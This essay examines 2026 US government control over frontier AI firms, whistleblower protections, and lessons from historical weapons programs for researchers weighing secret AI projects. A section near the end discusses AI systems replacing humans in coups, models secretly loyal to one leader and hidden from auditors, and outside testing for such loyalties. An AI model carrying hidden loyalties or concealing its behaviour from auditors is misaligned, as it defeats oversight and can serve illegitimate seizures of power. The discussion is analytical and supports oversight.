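On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had planned to sign a nearly identical order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, R&D World reports, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks argued that its 90-day review would slow American companies in the race with China. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortens that period to at most 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are "covered", and companies may then give the government early access to those models, subject to nondisclosure and insider-risk rules. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing".

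Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5, but in practice the whole public lost access until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it got permission for a broad release on July 8.

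*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the program is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but Conner's October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), notes that it was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who could read it. Both articles give one man's view, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the political right, had already reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the events of June support that conclusion.

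The Pentagon has also moved closer to the companies. Eight of them agreed in May to put their AI on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a June memorandum ordered agencies to end AI programs with unauthorized corporate provisions, which would seem to cover limits like the ones Anthropic insisted on. Trump also told reporters he would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

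None of this is nationalization, because the government influences when companies release models but doesn't own the companies or direct their research. The vice president said in September that the administration would rather work with the industry than regulate it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). People often call the Genesis Mission a "Manhattan Project for AI" (CFOtech US, 2025, *Explained*), but the label hardly fits a plan to turn government data into scientific discoveries with help from companies and universities. The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, leads the mission. By July, agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

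Commentators disagree about whether the government should go further. The journalist Spencer Ackerman demands public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he does not trust oligarchs with what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a reflex that follows every major new technology. The more immediate problem for the companies' employees is that a classified test already helps decide what happens to their models, and most employees lack the clearance to see it.

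### Leaving, knowing and telling

The table compares the old weapons programs with American AI companies in late 2026 and a plausible secret American project. The last column is conjecture.

| | Historical weapons programs | AI companies, late 2026 | A secret American AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Easy in the United States, dangerous in the Soviet Union and Iraq | Easy, with rivals hiring | Legal, but perhaps with no comparable employer left |
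| Secrecy | Undertakings and compartments; in Iraq, a death threat | Company nondisclosure agreements; clearances for a few | Clearances and criminal penalties for most research staff |
| Knowing the final use | Clear to senior people, hidden from many others | Civilian uses visible, classified uses not | Unclear to almost everyone who builds general models |
| Outside inspection | Little before defeat or defection forced it | Some government testing, on unpublished terms | None, unless Congress or a treaty requires it |
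| Legal protection for whistleblowers | None that helped | A California law for some staff; a federal bill still in committee | Official channels only |
| Treaty ban | On germ weapons from 1975 and on Iraq's bomb; none on the 1940s atomic bombs | None | None |

An American researcher who wanted to leave would be far better off than Jafar Dhia Jafar or a Soviet biologist. But quitting is easy today mainly because a rival company will quickly hire the researcher, and merging the companies would end that. Classified work would also leave gaps in a résumé, as it did for weapons designers at Los Alamos. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a secret project might shut out many foreign researchers, whereas the wartime bomb project depended heavily on refugees.

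Secrecy has a serious justification in an AI project, because a rival who steals a finished model has a working copy, whereas a country that stole bomb drawings still had years of work to do. James Franck, who wanted the bomb held back, also accepted that the Army had to be strict about secrecy. But secrecy makes it much harder for people who notice something wrong to report it, and the law does little to help them.

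California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so other engineers who discover a danger may not be protected. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could exclude much of a federal project's work.

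Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would let AI workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. By June 2026, the Senate had only sent the bill to committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in its favor, and that companies allegedly have nondisclosure and severance agreements that discourage people from speaking up.

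Neither law would protect someone who gave classified material to a newspaper, as Vil Mirzayanov did in Moscow. Soviet scientists had nothing comparable to the American system, in which staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress. But officials can still obstruct the process. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's call to the Ukrainian president for weeks. The current holder of that office helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

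Disclosure would also achieve less, because no treaty forbids a secret AGI project. Vladimir Pasechnik's information was so damaging because the Soviet Union had promised not to do what he described. If someone revealed a secret American AGI project, the government could reply that it was only doing its job.

### Work with no moment of being read in

Soviet biologists learned in stages, as they signed for each new level of access, that their research was for weapons. Most of them responded badly, but they all eventually knew. Someone who improves an AI model's reasoning may never find out that the work is used for weapons. The same improvement helps the model read medical scans, write software and pick targets, and the military can adopt the finished model later without telling the people who built it. The project would need no cover story, because the work really is general-purpose.

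Anyone who waits to learn the truth about a project before deciding whether to take part may never learn it. Daan Goosen's team at Roodeplaat had to agree not to ask for details. AI researchers can ask and still learn nothing useful, because their managers may not know either.

One reasonable reply is that the civilian benefits of a general model are probably much larger than those of Roodeplaat's animal vaccines and come from the same work, so it is fairer to count them in its favor. It would also be strange to condemn everyone who improves a technology that armies use, since that would include people who make trucks. But people who train a model on classified targeting data, or remove its tendency to refuse military requests, know roughly what it is for. The larger group that builds the general model faces most of the uncertainty about purpose and needs some other signal to act on.

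### When AI agents do the research

Scientists can bargain with a program only while it needs them. The Army gave way at Camp Detrick in 1952 because it could not easily replace the people who were leaving. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may weaken this leverage as they take over more of the research.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate, from soldiers to clerks, and that coups have failed when enough of them refused. If AI systems can do those jobs, their refusal may not stop a coup. They also worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and about a few officials having exclusive access to the best models. A single secret project would make such access much easier to arrange. Their subject is coups, but a weapons program that needs few scientists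 can ignore scientists' objections in the same way. The replaceability argument, which has usually been weaker than the people who used it thought, would then become stronger.

One reason for doubt is that AI agents may take over some kinds of research work much sooner than others. Until then, the people who can do the remaining work may be harder to replace than ever.

A smaller staff might also make each person more dangerous to the project. Pasechnik was valuable to the British because of what he knew, and replacing him with a machine could not have undone what he told them. But managers can vet and watch fifty people more closely than five thousand.

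The AI systems themselves might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build models that will not help with a coup, and to let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties. This could work well in a company with many customers and competitors, but in a secret project the people whose orders the model is supposed to refuse might also control its training. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also suggests that the military does not want models with limits set by others.

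### Deciding in advance

A researcher who joins a project because of a rival could write down, before joining, what would end that reason. Joseph Rotblat had one clear condition and left when it failed, whereas Robert Wilson could never explain why he had stayed. Conditions like these can be observed even from inside a compartment:

- The rival program turns out not to exist, or stops. This was Rotblat's reason for leaving.
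- Managers reveal that the purpose is different from the one they gave at the start. Sergei Popov reached this point and stayed.
- Security officers forbid a departing colleague to explain why. They did this to Rotblat, and Wilson never learned his reasons.
- The only person who can answer questions about the work is the one in charge of it. André Immelman took his doubts to Wouter Basson and got nothing but reassurance.
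- Someone asks for a model that obeys one office and hides this from auditors. No historical case matches it.

People can always reinterpret their own conditions, as Immelman did when he resigned himself to murder, so it helps to give a copy of them to a friend outside. This has to happen before they sign the secrecy agreement, because discussing their reasons afterward may be a crime. Researchers who would rather not join would do better to say so together and in public, like the physicists who signed the missile-defense pledge. Anyone who intends to stay to have influence could set a date by which that influence should have changed something. Sakharov could point to the 1963 test-ban treaty, but most people who give this reason have no comparable result.

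If an AI company expects to take on classified work, it could promise staff that they can transfer to other projects without losing pay, and let people who leave in protest keep shares they have already earned. Project Coast's managers stood to receive a large payout at the end, which gave them a strong reason to stay and keep quiet. Employers could also put in writing that departing staff may state their reasons in general terms. Letting Rotblat do so would have done the Manhattan Project little harm, since his reason for leaving contained no technical secret.

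Lawmakers have the most to do if a state project looks likely. They could require the president to certify every year, with evidence, that the threat that prompted the project still exists, because nobody stopped the American bomb project to ask that question in 1944 or 1945. They could give cleared researchers a direct route to members of Congress. They could also keep the program's reviewers off its payroll and out of its offices, since the committee meant to judge Camp Detrick ended up lobbying for its budget. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure rules and access to the courts for any restriction on AI models, and its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special congressional committee on automated AI research. If the project is a response to China, inspection would have to cover both countries. The Biological Weapons Convention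 had no inspectors, which is partly why Ken Alibek could go on believing for sixteen years that the Americans were cheating.
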